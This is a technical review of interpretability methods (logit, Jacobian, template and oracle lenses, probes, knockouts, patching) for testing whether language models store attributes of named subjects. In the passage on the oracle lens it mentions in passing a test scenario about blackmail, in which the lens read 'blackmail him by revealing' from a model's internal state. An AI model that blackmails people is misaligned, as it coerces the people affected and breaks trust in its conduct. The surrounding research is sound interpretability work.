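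How much more a comparison with another subject rules out depends on which subject is chosen. "Europe" would count as specific to Germany if the comparison were a musician, but not if it were France. Kukreja and colleagues also found that MLP outputs at words such as "Computers", in sentences unrelated to the question, favour words associated with them. A positive result can therefore come from ordinary word association, without any recall of facts about a named individual.

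Rohweder and colleagues build a same-type comparison into one version of the entity lens. Before projecting, it subtracts the representations of other subjects:

$$\mathrm{CEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s_e - s_i)$$

Here $s_e$ is the representation of the subject, $s_i$ is that of a reference subject of the same type, and $J_i$ is the Jacobian at that reference. For Russia, with Spain and Italy as references, the subtraction should lower "Europe" and raise "Kremlin". It also lowers true attributes that the subject shares with the references. If the subject and all the references are French, the lens lowers "French". In a test on 61 French people, its readings got worse as more of the references were French.

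The results also suggest that categories are much easier to read than individual facts. The right sport was in the lens's top five for 36% of 318 athletes, but the right university was there for none of 91 people. One reason is that the model's answer began with the token "University" for 54 of the 91, so finding that token in the top five would not have identified the institution.

### Names that give the answer away

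A model can derive an attribute from a name alone, even if the person never appeared in its training data. One GPT-2 attention head that Geva and colleagues examined maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish"; "Hiro" to "Japanese"; and "oglu" to "Turkish". Finding "Swedish" among the top projected tokens for a little-known Sven is therefore no evidence that the model retrieved information about him in particular.

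Saynova and colleagues, whose filters flagged 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts, built a dataset to separate such cases from real recall. It is called PRISM, and they made a version each for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. It covers seven relations, such as place of birth and country of origin, with at least five wordings for each. They count a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings. The samples fall into four groups:

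- *Exact recall*: the prediction is confident and correct, the subject has more than 1,000 annual Wikipedia page views, and no filter detects a shortcut. An example is "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Singapore".
- *Heuristics*: the prediction is confident although the subject is invented. GPT-2 XL gives "Japan" as the citizenship of the fictitious Hirashima Hideyoshi.
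- *Guesswork*: the subject is real but little known, and the prediction is in the top three for only one wording.
- *Generic text*: the sentence comes from Wikipedia and its next word is not a fact.

The groups are large, but for GPT-2 XL the 1,322 samples of exact recall cover only 191 different facts. The researchers then repeated Geva and colleagues' attention knockout on each group. The table shows the approximate largest fall in the probability of GPT-2 XL's prediction.

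| Group | Subject blocked | Other positions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | Little or none | 20% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

The subject matters more for exact recall than the original study's 60% figure suggested, and much less for the other groups. This supports the enrichment account for exact recall, where it should apply, and suggests that the original figures were averages over different processes.

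Saynova and colleagues also used causal tracing, the same corrupt-and-restore test that Choe and colleagues ran. For exact recall, MLP outputs in the middle layers at the last subject token mattered most. For heuristics, no position stood out. When they mixed roughly equal numbers of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork samples, the average effect again peaked at the last subject token, although about two thirds of the samples came from groups without a clear peak there. An average over CounterFact could hide the same kind of mixture.

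Blocking the subject had little effect in the heuristics group, which is surprising because a name cue has to come from the name. The effect is weak partly because the group includes prompts whose wording suggests the answer, making the subject irrelevant. But even for name cues alone, the probability fell only slightly. The cue may have reached the last position in layers outside the blocked window, or the model may have combined several weak signals there. In either case, an invented name could produce a list with "Japan" near the top without the model later extracting "Japan" from the name the way it extracts a remembered fact.

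PRISM doesn't separate exact recall from heuristics perfectly. Its exact-recall subjects are well known and its heuristics subjects are invented, so the groups differ in more than one respect. The filters also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL confidently assigned the invented subjects "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" to anthropology, presumably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. PRISM excludes such samples because no filter explained them, but they show that a surname can suggest a profession as well as a country.

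Saynova and colleagues did not measure the attributes rate on PRISM, but their invented names would make a good control for it. An invented person has no Wikipedia paragraphs, so the candidate set has to come from a real person with a similar name. A researcher could read several invented Dutch names and score their lists against the candidate set for Philippus van Limborch, a Dutch theologian. If those lists also contain "Dutch" and "Amsterdam", these words are weak evidence that the model has retrieved facts about van Limborch himself. Words about theology that appear only for the real name are better evidence.

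Little-known real people are a useful check because they have true attributes that the model probably never learned. If their lists score nearly as high as those of famous people with similar names, with candidate sets of equal size, the rate mostly measures name cues and categories. Misleading names are the most informative. For example, Alberto Fujimori was a president of Peru with a Japanese surname, so if "Peru" appeared in the list at the last token of his name, it would be hard to explain from the name alone.

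### Attributes from earlier in the prompt

In "Apple bought Beats Music", attention can copy "Apple" into the vector at "Music" even if the model has never learned who owns Beats Music. Kukreja and colleagues found heads that copy words from an unrelated opening sentence to the last position of the prompt, even without a repeated phrase to trigger them. A model processes that position like any other, so such heads could also copy words to the last token of a name.

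Context can also change which attributes a subject representation contains without stating those attributes. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines facts that change over time, using prompts that give the relevant year. In four open-weight models, the year shifted the representation at the last subject token towards what was true in that year. A reading from such a prompt therefore reflects both the model's knowledge of the subject and the year in the prompt.

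To remove both effects, a researcher can read the name with only a start-of-text marker or an unrelated sentence before it. Without either, a one-token name would occupy the first position of the text, which GPT-like models treat atypically. An unrelated sentence seems safe, because in Kukreja and colleagues' tests, adding one of about 12 tokens, or a paragraph of about 100, left their measure of subject enrichment effectively unchanged.

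If "Apple" ranks high at "Music" both in "Apple bought Beats Music" and in "Beats Music" alone, the earlier mention isn't needed to explain it. If it ranks high only in the full sentence, the model may be copying it, or may need the context to identify the subject. For example, "Iron Man" refers to a song after "Black Sabbath recorded", and a model that then promotes "guitar" may be recalling a fact about that song. A false statement helps to separate the two cases. If "Sony bought Beats Music" raises "Sony" at "Music" as much as the true sentence raises "Apple", the lens is probably showing a word copied from the context.

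### Which claims the controls protect

The next-token comparison tests the claim of readability by checking whether the listed words are attributes or just likely continuations. The mismatched-subject control tests the claim of presence by checking whether the information is about this particular subject or only its category.

Two controls help rule out results that only look like enrichment. With invented names, a researcher can exclude attributes suggested by the name's form, including cues that attention heads turn into attribute words. Running the name alone excludes attributes that came from the rest of the prompt. It also shows whether the model adds attributes before any question calls for them, which an enrichment stage requires.

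None of these controls tests whether the model uses the attributes found in the vector, because they only change the input or the scoring and then read the vector again.

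## Finding attributes that the projection misses

When an attention sublayer in GPT-2 extracts the right answer, that answer has an average rank of 999.5 in the projection of the subject representation. Geva and colleagues measured this rank at the layer where the extraction happens, usually in the upper part of the network, where the logit lens works fairly well. The average rank is just inside the top 2% of the vocabulary but far outside the top 50 tokens used to compute the attributes rate.

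Very different sets of ranks can have the same average. If nine answers ranked 50th and a tenth ranked 9,545th, the average would also be 999.5, but nine of the ten could still count toward the attributes rate. The average therefore shows that the projection misses some answers badly, but doesn't show whether it misses most of them.

A random token would have an average rank of about 25,000, so the subject representation seems to favour the right answer. But answers such as "Apple" and "French" are common words, which the lens may favour for any subject. Comparing a single word across subjects, as with "hockey" for Messier and Montana, corrects for this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also scores single words with the Jacobian lens to check whether a particular concept is present. This method has no cutoff, so it can be used even when a word ranks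 1,000th, but the researcher needs to know in advance which attribute to look for.

A lens also rarely finds some attributes in newer models. Rohweder and colleagues compared the entity lens with OLMo-3-7B's free text and found the right constellation in the text for 48% of 361 stars, but in the lens's top five for only 6%. For company headquarters the figures were 23% and 2%, and for national currencies 20% and 3%. Some of the gap may arise because the model retrieves the constellation only after it has begun a sentence about the star's position, in which case the lens has not missed anything.

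### Attributes that take several tokens

A vocabulary projection can return only single tokens from the vocabulary, so an attribute that takes several tokens can appear only in pieces, and one piece may not identify the attribute. For example, Joe Montana's main team, the San Francisco 49ers, would probably appear as "San", which is also the start of "San Diego" and "San Antonio".

Gurnee and colleagues measured this effect in the Jacobian lens using 126 prompts that require an unspoken intermediate concept, whose name is one to four tokens long. They counted a concept as found if it was in the lens's top ten. The lens found single-token concepts well, but its success fell sharply as the names got longer. For "photosynthesis", the closest result was "phot". Averaging the scores of a name's tokens did not help.

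They then built a template lens, which has one direction for each of about 12,700 common words, however many tokens a word takes. For each word $w$, they asked Claude to write short passages that lead up to $w$ and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged its vectors at the final position, which gives $\mu_w$. The direction for the word is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

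where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the vectors over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to $w$.

The template lens did about equally well at every length, and only slightly worse than the Jacobian lens on single tokens. It ranked "photosynthesis" near the top as a whole word. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate concepts. So if it shows an attribute in an earlier layer than the logit lens does, that is weak evidence that the attribute is present that early. A few words also appear in its top results for many texts they have no clear relation to, and the researchers removed these words from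 the vocabulary.

A further problem for subject representations is that each template is made from contexts where its word comes next, and "San Francisco 49ers" does not come next after "Joe Montana". The template could miss the team for the same reason that the tuned lens can miss "Apple" after "Beats Music".

The template lens also needs a list of words in advance, which is impractical for long phrases. Gurnee and colleagues therefore trained a second model to propose phrases whose templates add up to roughly the original vector. In a test scenario about blackmail, this oracle lens returned "blackmail him by revealing", while the Jacobian lens returned the fragment "black". Unlike a list of words, a phrase like this shows how concepts fit together. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens accounted for an average of 31% of the variation in the vectors (after rescaling), leaving more than two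 thirds unexplained.

### Properties that the model uses without their names

A model can also represent a property while the word for it stays far down the ranking. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for verb tense from the difference between the average vectors for past-tense and present-tense text. They then removed the part of this difference that the Jacobian lens can read. Real past-tense sentences moved the probe by about six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the lens's list.

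The reverse happened when they showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine it was Python. The name "python" rose in the lens by several standard deviations, while the probe for actual Python code hardly moved. A word in the list may therefore reflect a topic the prompt raised rather than a property of the text the model is reading.

In another experiment, the model continued eleven passages with a fixed line width. It broke its lines at roughly the right column, which requires some record of how many characters each line has, yet no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the model's answer was nearly always correct. The information was available both times, but it was in a form the lens could read only when the task called for a number.

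Subjects probably have properties of this kind too. The choice between "was" and "were" depends on whether a name is singular or plural, and the choice of pronoun depends on whether a person is male or female. Neither choice requires the word "plural" or "female" to score high at the end of the name. If the subject representation holds such properties, the attributes rate will mostly miss them. Wikipedia paragraphs about a person also rarely contain the word "singular", so even if the lens returned it, it would not match the candidate set.

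### Attention heads as decoders

The model has its own means of reading a subject representation, namely the attention heads that extract attributes from it. A head multiplies each vector it attends to by its value and output matrices. Together these form a single matrix, $W_{VO}$, which can turn a direction that the unembedding matrix does not recognise into one that it does. Chughtai and colleagues use this to turn a head into a probe. They act as if the head put all its attention on the last subject token and compute, for each token $v$,

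$$z_v = u_v \cdot W_{VO}\,x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the subject representation, $u_v$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, and the formula leaves out normalisation. No one trains this probe. It consists entirely of weights that the model already uses.

The earlier example of the rotated model shows how a head can reveal an attribute that the logit lens misses. After layer 1, the vector at "Music" is $(2, -2, 5)$, and the logit lens puts "Apple" last with a score of −4, because the model has stored the owner along the third coordinate. Suppose a head copies the third coordinate into the second and discards everything else. Its output is $(0, 5, 0)$, which gives "Apple" a score of 10 and "song" a score of 5.

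The same head would also rank "Apple" first before layer 1 has stored anything. The vector is then $(2, -2, 1)$ and the head's output is $(0, 1, 0)$, which gives "Apple" a score of 2 and "song" a score of 1. The ranking carries almost no information because this head can write in only one direction. It is more useful to compare the score of "Apple" before layer 1, which is 2, with its score after layer 1, which is 10.

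Some real heads are nearly as narrow. In Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head in layer 22 that extracts "basketball" but no other sport. A head in layer 17 is broader and extracts several related facts about a country, such as its currency and cities. Testing a head that promotes basketball requires control subjects who don't play it, and the researchers report that no sport is extracted for Stephen Hawking. They judged the results by inspecting examples, so there is no overall accuracy figure to compare with the logit lens's.

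The heads that Chughtai and colleagues studied show that the relevant attribute is in a form the model can read by layer 17 or 22, but not when it first appeared. Someone could apply the layer-22 head to the vector from layer 5, but that head works in layer 22's coordinates. A low score could mean either that the attribute is absent or that it is encoded in different coordinates, the same ambiguity as in an early logit-lens reading.

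### A linear map for each relation

A head reads whatever its weights allow, which may not be the relation of interest. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, build a separate decoder for each relation. For "plays the instrument", the decoder should turn the representation of Miles Davis into "trumpet" and that of Carol Jantsch into "tuba". It has the form

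$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

where LRE stands for linear relational embedding and $s$ is the subject representation. To obtain $W$, the researchers take eight subjects whose answers the model knows and compute the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to each subject's representation, then average the eight matrices. The vector $b$ is the average of what remains of the final vector after they subtract this linear part.

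The number $\beta$ compensates for the fact that the derivatives underestimate how strongly the answer depends on the subject. Rohweder and colleagues rewrite the formula in a way that shows why it matters:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(s_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)\big]$$

Here $f(s_i)$ is the model's own final vector for example subject $s_i$, $J_i$ is the Jacobian at that subject, and $n$ is the number of examples. The first term is the same for every new subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for a set of musicians it gives "guitar" a score of 10 and "trumpet" a score of 7. For Miles Davis, the second term adds 2 to "trumpet" when $\beta = 1$, so "guitar" still scores higher, 10 to 9. When $\beta = 2$, it adds 4, and "trumpet" scores higher, 11 to 10. If $\beta$ is too small, the decoder gives nearly every musician the same instrument.

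Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J: 26 were factual and the rest concerned common sense, language or social bias. They used only facts that the model gets right (4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples) and measured how often the map and the full model gave the same first token for new subjects. They call this rate the map's faithfulness. It exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations.

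They compared the map with four simpler or weaker alternatives, each of which leaves something out.

| Decoder | What it applies to the subject | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The unembedding matrix alone | Any information about the relation |
| Translation | A fixed vector, added to the representation | A change of coordinates |
| Linear regression | A map fitted to eight example answers | The model's own derivatives |
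| Same map, earlier input | The relation's map, computed from the token embedding | The work of the early layers |

The relation-specific map did best in every category. Its advantage over the logit lens would not mean much by itself, because a decoder that already encodes that the answer should be an instrument has a much easier task than one that must choose among 50,000 tokens. The translation is a fairer comparison because it also encodes this information, yet it does clearly worse than the map. For many relations, the attribute seems to be present along directions that only a change of coordinates can reveal, which would explain why the logit lens misses it.

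The method works badly for other relations, such as company chief executives, even on companies for which GPT-J gives the right name. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, where the map for a country's capital agrees with the model 87.5% of the time and the map for a person's father only 7.5%. A failure does not prove that the attribute is missing. The model may encode it in a way that no linear map can decode, or it may look up the father only at a later position, after the relation has appeared in the sentence.

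The entity lens also does badly on fathers. It uses no information about the relation, yet across 28 relations, a relation's linear map tended to be more faithful when the lens ranked the model's answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.74). The two methods therefore share many of their misses, and checking a lens with a linear map won't recover everything the lens leaves out.

The maps' advantage is real in some of the exceptions and only apparent in others. The map for a person's gender was 29 percentage points more faithful than the lens score would predict. The model can represent gender without ranking the word for it high, but there are also only two possible answers. The map for universities was 26 points more faithful than predicted, largely because it matched the uninformative first token "University".

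Hernandez and colleagues turned the maps into an "attribute lens". At each layer, it displays the most likely answers for one relation, such as the instrument a person plays, where the logit lens would display the next token. They report that it can reveal an attribute even when the model's output doesn't contain it. It is therefore the most direct of these decoders for testing whether an attribute appears earlier than the logit lens suggests. The faithfulness scores don't show this, because the researchers searched for a layer that worked well for each relation. A good map at layer 15 means that the answer is decodable there, but it may have been decodable at layer 8 as well.

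### Trained probes and verbal descriptions

With enough labelled examples, a researcher can train a linear probe directly, without using the model's derivatives. For athletes' sports, the probe would learn one set of weights per sport and predict the sport with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues used such probes in *Fact Finding* (2023), a study of how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. Rohweder and colleagues cite their work and that of Geva and colleagues for the view that the lookup depends largely on the name, not on the words before it.

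A probe can use any direction that predicts the label, even one that doesn't match the output's coordinates. It can therefore succeed in layers where the logit lens returns fragments, and researchers can train a separate probe for each layer to correct for drift. But because any predictive direction will do, success in an early layer is less informative for a probe than for the logit lens. The probe may be using a correlate of the sport, such as nationality or the era in which a name was common.

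*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model itself to decode a vector. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt that repeats several items, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. As the model processes this prompt, the researcher replaces its vector at the question mark with the vector under study. The model should then continue the pattern of repetition by describing what the inserted vector contains. Other prompts elicit a particular attribute. For example, if the inserted vector comes from "United Kingdom" and the prompt is for the largest city, the model should answer "London".

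The method can return names of any length and does not assume that the information is linear. But ordinary models are not trained on transplanted vectors, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model may distort or lose part of a vector's content. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that an attribute is absent.

*LatentQA* (Pan and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by training a decoder model on internal vectors paired with questions and answers about them, so that it learns to handle such input. Later versions use more varied data to stop the decoder from memorising superficial matches between vectors and descriptions.

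When one of these methods succeeds with a vector from an early layer, it is even harder than with a probe to tell at which layer the model retrieved the attribute. A vector from layer 3 of "Mark Messier" might lead the model to write "hockey", which the logit lens would certainly not have shown that early. But, as in Pal and colleagues' experiment, the layers after the insertion could have retrieved the word.

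### When the decoder supplies the fact

Any of these decoders could in principle give a correct answer that the subject representation does not contain. If the vector identifies the subject, the decoder can supply the fact from its own weights. A researcher has to rule this out to show that the representation holds "hockey".

A trained probe can memorise its training labels. GPT-2's vectors have 1,600 coordinates, so a linear probe has 1,600 weights for each sport. If the vectors for 1,000 athletes are linearly independent, some set of weights will fit any labels exactly, even random ones, because the fit for each sport involves only 1,000 equations in 1,600 unknowns. Perfect accuracy on the training athletes would therefore not be evidence that the model encodes which sport they play.

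Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this effect. The researcher gives each athlete a random sport, trains a second probe on these false labels, and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Suppose the data contain several sentences about each athlete, and sentences about the same person are in both the training set and the test set. The real probe might score 90% and the control probe 80% (again, these numbers are invented), a selectivity of only 10 points, because most of the real probe's apparent success would come from recognising names.

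Testing on held-out subjects solves the problem more directly. If no athlete in the test set was in the training set, the control probe cannot predict the random labels and should score about 33% with three equally common sports. The real probe can do better only if the vectors of new athletes resemble those of players of the same sport. For example, the probe has to get Mark Messier's sport from his representation if he was not in its training data.

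The decoder's accuracy on held-out subjects may still come from their names, because it can learn rules that apply to new names without having memorised those individuals. Misleading names such as Alberto Fujimori's and a comparison with a probe trained on the name's token embeddings are both useful controls here too. Only accuracy above that probe's is evidence of enrichment.

A more complex probe can compute more of the attribute itself instead of reading it from the representation. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that sufficiently flexible mappings can make even a randomly initialised network appear to carry out a chosen computation. They recommend using simple probes and comparing the results with those of the same probe trained on random representations. If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the representation may encode the sport in a nonlinear form, or the probe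 may be computing it from other features.

Relation-specific maps are largely safe from memorisation because each uses only eight examples and Hernandez and colleagues test it on other subjects. But the maps can make a fact seem to be in the subject representation when a later attention head supplies it, as can the Jacobian lens and Chughtai and colleagues' head-based probes. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found subject-attribute mappings in 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45. The heads that appeared most often in their analysis each encode hundreds of mappings.

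Hernandez and colleagues address part of this by comparing a map computed from the token embedding with one computed from a middle layer. If the later heads could supply the answers from the name alone, the embedding map should work well, but it does much worse than the middle-layer map. They conclude that the early layers enrich the subject. This inference is reasonable, but some of the gap could be approximation error, because the embedding map replaces the entire network with one linear step, while the other map replaces only the layers after the middle one.

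Testing on held-out subjects does little to stop a verbal decoder from supplying attributes itself, because the decoder is a language model that already contains facts about Mark Messier, whether or not he appeared in its training questions. Barez and colleagues report that the problem is severe in existing systems. Decoders often seem to reconstruct the original text from the vector and then answer from that text. Given the vector for "Messier", such a decoder would recover the name and then produce "hockey" from its own stored facts, as it would for any other question about him.

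A better control would use a decoder that doesn't know the fact. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on invented facts about unfamiliar names, take the subject representations from that copy, and have the original model describe them. The original has never encountered the invented facts, so if it names them correctly more often than chance, they must have been in the vectors. A failure would be inconclusive, because fine-tuning may also shift the coordinates slightly, which could cause the original model to misread the vectors.

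## Testing whether the model builds and uses what the lens shows

Even a perfect reading of a vector can't show which layers wrote an attribute or whether the model relies on it. To find out, researchers remove or replace part of the computation at the subject tokens and measure what changes later in the model.

### Removing sublayers at the subject

Geva and colleagues tested construction with a sublayer knockout. At the last subject token, they set the outputs of one kind of sublayer to zero for ten consecutive layers and let the rest of the model run as usual. For MLP sublayers starting at layer $\ell$, this means

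$$m_s^{\ell'} = 0 \quad \text{for} \quad \ell' = \ell,\ \ell+1,\ \dots,\ \ell+9$$

where $s$ is the position of the last subject token. The attention version sets $a_s^{\ell'}$ to zero instead. They then projected the subject representation at a later layer and computed the attributes rate.

In GPT-2, they took this reading at layer 40, where the rate is normally close to 50%. Removing the early MLP sublayers cut the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%. The patterns were similar at other layers of GPT-2 and at layer 22 of GPT-J.

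Both figures are relative reductions. An 88% cut leaves a rate of about 6%, or three hits in a list of 50, barely above the 4.1% for the average of the name's token embeddings. Without the attention sublayers, the rate is still roughly 35% or more.

The small effect of attention needs explaining, because information about "Joe" can reach the position of "Montana" only through attention. If removing ten layers of attention there leaves more than two thirds of the rate, either the remaining attention layers compensate or many of the hits depend only on the last token. Comparing names that have a distinctive last token with names like "Joe Montana" would help distinguish these explanations.

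### What a falling attributes rate leaves open

The knockout measures its outcome with the logit lens, so it can't distinguish losing information from making it unreadable to the lens. In the rotated model from the earlier example, removing layer 2 lowers the logit of "Apple" from 12 to −4. The fact stored by layer 1 is still in the vector, but in coordinates that the lens can't read, and this accounts for half of the drop.

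In GPT-2, the most damaging knockouts are early, so more than 20 layers remain that could convert whatever is left. But those layers were trained on vectors that include the early MLP outputs. Suppose an MLP sublayer outputs $(3, 1)$ for Mark Messier and $(3, -1)$ for Joe Montana. Only the second coordinate distinguishes the two players. Setting the output to zero removes the distinction, but it also lowers the first coordinate by 3 for both, which may produce a vector unlike any the later layers received in training. Ten such changes in a row could make the later layers fail for reasons unrelated to attributes.

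Mean ablation avoids much of this problem. It replaces each output with the average over many subjects:

$$m_s^{\ell} \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_{s_i}^{\ell}$$

In the example, both players get $(3, 0)$, which keeps the shared part and removes only the part that differs between subjects. Averaging over only athletes makes the test stricter, because the model keeps what the MLPs contribute for athletes in general and loses only what they contribute for Messier specifically.

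Removing early MLP outputs might also do more damage than removing attention outputs simply because the MLP outputs are larger. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) control for size by comparing each of their edits with eight random changes of the same length. They edit the vector at the end of a question rather than at the subject, but the same control would work here. If random changes as large as the early MLP outputs also cut the attributes rate by 88%, the knockout would provide little evidence about what those outputs contain.

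The most useful addition would be to measure the model's answer as well as the word list, by checking whether the model still completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" after a mean ablation at "Music". The two results together are more informative than either alone.

| | The model still answers correctly | The answer is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes rate falls | The sublayers made words readable that this answer did not need in that form | The sublayers supplied something the answer needs, or the intervention caused general damage |
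| Attributes rate holds | The sublayers were not needed for either | The answer depended on something other than the listed words |

Geva and colleagues report only the attributes rate for this intervention. Their result is good evidence that the early MLPs are needed for the later word list, but it does not establish that these sublayers added the words in the list.

### Feeding early representations to later layers

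Patching can test whether the model uses the processing at the subject. Geva and colleagues took GPT-2's vectors at the subject after layers 0 (the embeddings), 1, 5, 10 and 20, and fed them to the attention sublayers in all later layers in place of those layers' own subject vectors. They then counted how often attention still produced the eventual answer as its top word (an extraction event).

Using early subject representations lowered the usual extraction rate of 68% by up to 50%, more than using early representations of the other words did. If the 50% drop is relative, extraction still occurs for about 34% of prompts in the worst case. That is close to the 30% that remain when the last position cannot attend to the subject at all, so the attention heads seem to extract almost nothing useful from the least processed subject vectors.

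Some of this effect probably has nothing to do with attributes. The extraction rate was 5% when the researchers replaced the non-subject positions with raw embeddings, but 59% when they used vectors from after layer 1. Layer 1 can hardly have added facts about Apple to "is owned by", so it must do something more general, such as converting embeddings into a format that the other layers can use. Geva and colleagues note that the first layer also accounts for a major part of the gain at the subject. A fairer measure of enrichment would be how much the next 20 layers add to the vectors from after layer 1.

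Identifying extraction events also depends on the lens, so this test does not count cases where a head passes on the answer in a form that a later MLP sublayer converts.

Hochman and colleagues avoid that problem by checking the model's actual answer. They freeze the subject representation at one layer, give the frozen vector to every later layer, and look for the earliest layer at which they can do this and still get a correct answer. On 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, that layer was on average about layer 8 in the 36-layer Qwen3 8B and layer 4 or 5 in LLaMA 3.1 8B.

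They then replaced the representation from that point on with that of another subject, for which the model gives a different answer. Both models stopped giving the correct answer in more than 99% of cases, so the later layers depend on something in the subject representation. But the two subjects differ in both identity and attribute, so this result does not show which of these the model uses.

The finished representation was often not enough by itself. When the researchers inserted it into the later layers but filled all the earlier layers with the other subject's vectors, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. Later positions may normally start reading from the subject before its representation is complete, in which case enrichment and extraction would overlap. Alternatively, the wrong subject's early vectors may have already passed misleading information to those positions.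 A separate test supports the first explanation: about half of LLaMA's cases and 64% of Qwen's needed at least one layer to pass correct information to later positions along the way.

### Early causes and late readings

In GPT-2, the early MLPs have the largest effect on the attributes rate, yet the published list for Mark Messier has no clear hockey word at layer 25. Similarly, in Llama models, freezing the subject after about five layers usually preserves the answer, but Gupta and colleagues found that single-token answers first reach a high rank around layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, and around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B. Part of this gap arises because they read the position where the model predicts the answer, and attention must first move the attribute there.

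The gap at the subject itself has two main explanations. In the *early storage* explanation, early MLPs write "hockey" into the representation in coordinates that the lens can't read, and later layers convert it. In the *late lookup* explanation, early layers combine the parts of the name into a vector that identifies Mark Messier, and later layers use this vector to look up his sport.

The sublayer knockout can't show whether early MLPs store the subject's attributes or identify the subject so that later layers can look them up. The word list at layer 40 collapses in both cases, because removing the early MLPs removes either the attributes themselves or what the later layers need to find them. Other tests should give different results for the two explanations, as the table shows for GPT-2.

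| Test | Early storage predicts | Late lookup predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe for the sport at layer 10 and test it on new players | It does much better than a probe on the name's tokens | It does little better than that probe |
| Freeze the subject representation at layer 10 | The model still answers correctly | The answer is lost, unless another position can look it up |
| Mean-ablate the MLPs in layers 25 to 35 at the subject | Hockey words may disappear while the answer survives | Hockey words and the answer both disappear |

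The freezing results are evidence against late lookup at the subject in LLaMA and Qwen. A frozen vector receives no further processing, so if freezing at layer 5 leaves the answer intact, layers 10 to 20 at that position can't be essential. The results are averages, though, and some facts needed many more layers. Most of the prompts also put the relation before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", so the relation may have influenced what the early layers did.

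The lookup could also happen at the last position. Attention might carry Merkel's identity there, and a later MLP might supply "German". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which examines GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B, describes MLPs that in effect apply a function to the contents of the residual stream by adding a component to it. If this happens at the last position, a subject representation can be enough to produce the answer without containing it. A freeze could therefore preserve the answer even with very little enrichment.

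Hochman and colleagues also looked for a step in which the model identifies the subject before retrieving facts about it. They used Patchscopes to try to recover the subject's full name from its vectors at the layers needed for each answer. This worked in only 12.9% of LLaMA's cases and 9.1% of Qwen's. The rate might be higher if models always formed a clear identity first, but a failed decoding is weak evidence that the identity was absent.

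Another result suggests that the same model can process a subject at different depths. Besides the shortest early route to an answer, Hochman and colleagues searched for other sets of layers that could process the subject and still produce the answer. They found one for about 80% of LLaMA's prompts and 83% of Qwen's. These alternative routes ended much later on average, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. The depth also depended on the intervention, moving to about layers 18 and 21 when the skipped layers received the subject's own earlier vector instead of another subject's. The researchers acknowledge that the models may not use these routes in an ordinary run. Still, if later layers can build what the answer needs, a search for the one layer that stores a fact may have no single correct result.

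Some evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits late lookup better. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured how close the resulting vector was to each country at every layer. In the early layers, the vector's position changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the model's depth, it was usually close to one country or the other. This measurement does not use a lens, but the change comes at about the depth where the Jacobian lens starts to return meaningful words. While the vector still represents a mixture of France and China, the model can't have finished retrieving facts specific to one of them. With an unambiguous name, however, retrieval could begin earlier.

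A third possibility is that early MLPs write attributes in readable coordinates, but too weakly for those attributes to appear among the top tokens. Geva and colleagues examined the vectors that contribute most to GPT-2's early MLP outputs. For the hockey player Brett Hull, one of these vectors in layer 4 promotes "Hockey", "NHL" and "League". Another in layer 4, for the composer Leonard Bernstein, promotes "violin", "opera" and "composer". So the output coordinates evidently work for at least some of what early layers write. Next-token guesses such as "Jr" could outweigh these contributions until later layers add more attribute information.

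These hand-picked examples come from 100 vectors in each of 20 layers, so some would match the subject by chance. A simple check is to track the logit of "hockey" for Messier minus its logit for Montana, instead of its rank. If the difference grows steadily from layer 4 onwards, attributes accumulate early and the top-50 cutoff hides them. If it rises suddenly around layer 30, the main remaining explanations are that the model stores the attributes early in other coordinates or that it looks them up late.

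### Lens directions as handles

To test use more directly, a researcher can change one attribute and leave the rest of the vector alone. The Jacobian lens provides directions for this. At each layer, the row of $U J_\ell$ that belongs to a token is the direction along which a vector raises that token's score. Ablation removes the vector's component along this direction. A swap exchanges two components:

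$$x' = x + \alpha V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}x$$

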